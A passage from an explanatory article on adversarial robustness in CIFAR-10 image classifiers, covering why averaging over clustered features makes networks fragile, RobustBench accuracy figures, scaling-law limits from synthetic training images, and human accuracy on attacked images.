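In one experiment, with 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, the size of that change is 17.5. The midpoint between two centres is 39.2 from each, so a classifier that recognised the clusters separately could tolerate a change more than twice as large.

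In the model with a hundred weak features, averaging them is the best way to predict the label, even though the average is fragile. In the clustered data, averaging does not improve accuracy, so the fragility comes entirely from the training method. Training on finer labels is a possible alternative to adversarial training. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that if the labels name the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent learns the clusters separately, and that merging its predictions into two classes afterwards gives a classifier as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor.

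They tested the remedy on CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes, from airplane to deer, into one class and the last five into another. A ResNet18 trained with the ten original labels resisted PGD attacks better on this two-class task than one trained with only the two merged labels. In another test, they froze most of a pretrained ResNet18 and trained new final layers. When they trained with two labels, each unit's weights pointed about equally towards all five original classes in its merged class. When they trained with ten labels, the weights pointed mostly towards one original class.

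These results support the mechanism, but they do not show that it explains much of the vulnerability of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. Those networks already train with ten labels and still fail completely under attack. Averaging could cause this only if the networks combine distinct patterns within a class, such as several parts of a cat. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that real networks do something similar. The proof requires the number of dimensions, *d*, to grow at least as fast as *k*¹⁰, where *k* is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion times a constant, though the effect appeared in their experiment with only 3,072 dimensions.

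### How accurate are robust classifiers on CIFAR-10?

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public ranking of robust networks. For CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 ranks first, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. A standard WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% and 0.00%, respectively. The newest entries date from 2024, as do the newest of the 98 robust networks from this ranking that Bunzel analysed in July 2026 (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

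Bunzel names a different leader, a network with an added component called MeanSparse, at 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%. The higher figure is probably from AutoAttack alone, a standard set of four attacks, and the lower one from a stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records a similar drop for a MeanSparse network, from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under an attack adapted to the network, which shows that AutoAttack can overstate robustness.

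The accuracy gap between robust and standard networks depends on which networks are compared. The leading robust network is 1.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the standard one in the same table. The ten most robust networks are on average 5.85 points below the best standard classifier Bunzel found, which reaches 99.50%. Across the whole collection, the average gap is 12.01 points to that classifier and 7.59 to a standard network of the same or a similar design.

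The leading network also remains fragile on many images. Tanner and colleagues split the error under attack into ordinary errors and boundary errors, which are correct answers that an attacker can still change. This network makes ordinary errors on 6.3% of the test set and boundary errors on 20.0%.

Training a network to resist small perturbations can make it less robust to other changes. On 1,000 test images with the thickest artificial fog, Croce and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for the standard network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. The network that Yin and colleagues trained with a low-pass filter had the same weakness. However, adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the alterations in CIFAR-10-C.

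### Extra and synthetic images

Much of the progress since 2020 has come with larger training sets. Croce and colleagues list several adversarially trained networks that all use the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The accuracies below are percentages, and the attacks use the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Year | Training images | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 only | 85.29 | 57.14 |
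| 2020 | With additional images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | With generated images | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | With images from better generators | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Training methods also improved over these years, so the additional images explain only part of the gain. But the two networks from 2020 come from the same paper, and in that comparison the additional images raised accuracy by 5.8 points on unaltered images and 8.7 points under attack.

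Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million adjustable weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E' .$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of images. *E′* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. Better generated images lower both *B′* and *E′*. The fit suggested that the best earlier network was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. A larger training run produced the current leader. Another network, trained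 only on generated images, reached 93.27% on unaltered photographs and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

The fitted curve levels off near 90% accuracy under attack, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The prediction therefore extends the curve to almost a billion times more computation than the data cover, so the exact limit is very uncertain.

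### Can people classify the attacked images?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the last 10% of accuracy on attacked images is achievable. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy is 90.46%, so the three were right on about 64% of the images that fooled the network. They did considerably better on the unaltered versions.

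The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly show the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for humans is 96.46%.

The human estimate comes from three researchers who knew the purpose of the study, which is a small and unusual sample. It also depends on which network the attack targeted. An earlier study cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on standard ones. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted limit may therefore be partly a coincidence.

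The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change the class a person sees, but an attacker targeting a robust network can sometimes use it to alter the features that people rely on. A classifier that uses those features as people do therefore could not score 100%.

### What does the gap measure?

Robust networks may have lower ordinary accuracy than standard ones because they give up useful non-robust features, or because robust features are hard to learn. The results for WideResNet-70-16 show that difficulty in learning caused a large part of the gap. The 2020 network, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, was 9.5 points less accurate than the standard WideResNet-28-10, while the 2023 network was only 1.5 points less accurate. The attack budget and test photographs were the same, so any useful pattern that the attack could reverse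 in 2020 was still reversible in 2023. Most of the 9.5-point loss was therefore not an unavoidable result of making a classifier robust.

Results at the smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.5 support the same conclusion. The most robust network in the table by Croce and colleagues has 95.54% accuracy on unaltered images and 84.97% under attack. On unaltered images, it is slightly more accurate than the standard network that Ilyas and colleagues used in 2019. Under attack, it is 14 points more accurate than their adversarially trained network, even though they tested theirs with PGD, a weaker attack.

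But standard classifiers have improved too, and the best are still almost six points more accurate than the most robust networks. Non-robust features may explain part of this gap. Low-variance directions alone allow 85% accuracy, so many such features are available, and some may help classify images whose coarse content is ambiguous. The gap could also come from network design and training, because the best standard classifiers differ from the robust ones in much more than the use of adversarial training.

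The two explanations also overlap, because the value of a feature depends on how many images a network can learn from. Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification can need far more examples than standard classification of the same data. With 50,000 photographs, a fragile but regular pattern may be the only clue to a class that a network can learn, while with hundreds of millions of images it may learn a robust clue to the same class. The Gaussian model cannot show this because its learner is given the exact means and variances. A fair test would be to train the same network design on the same photographs and generated images, once with standard and once with adversarial training, and increase the number of images step by step. If the gap in ordinary accuracy shrank towards zero, the non-robust features would have been substitutes for robust ones that the network needed more images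 to learn. If the gap levelled off above zero, what remained would be a better estimate of the accuracy that only non-robust features can provide.
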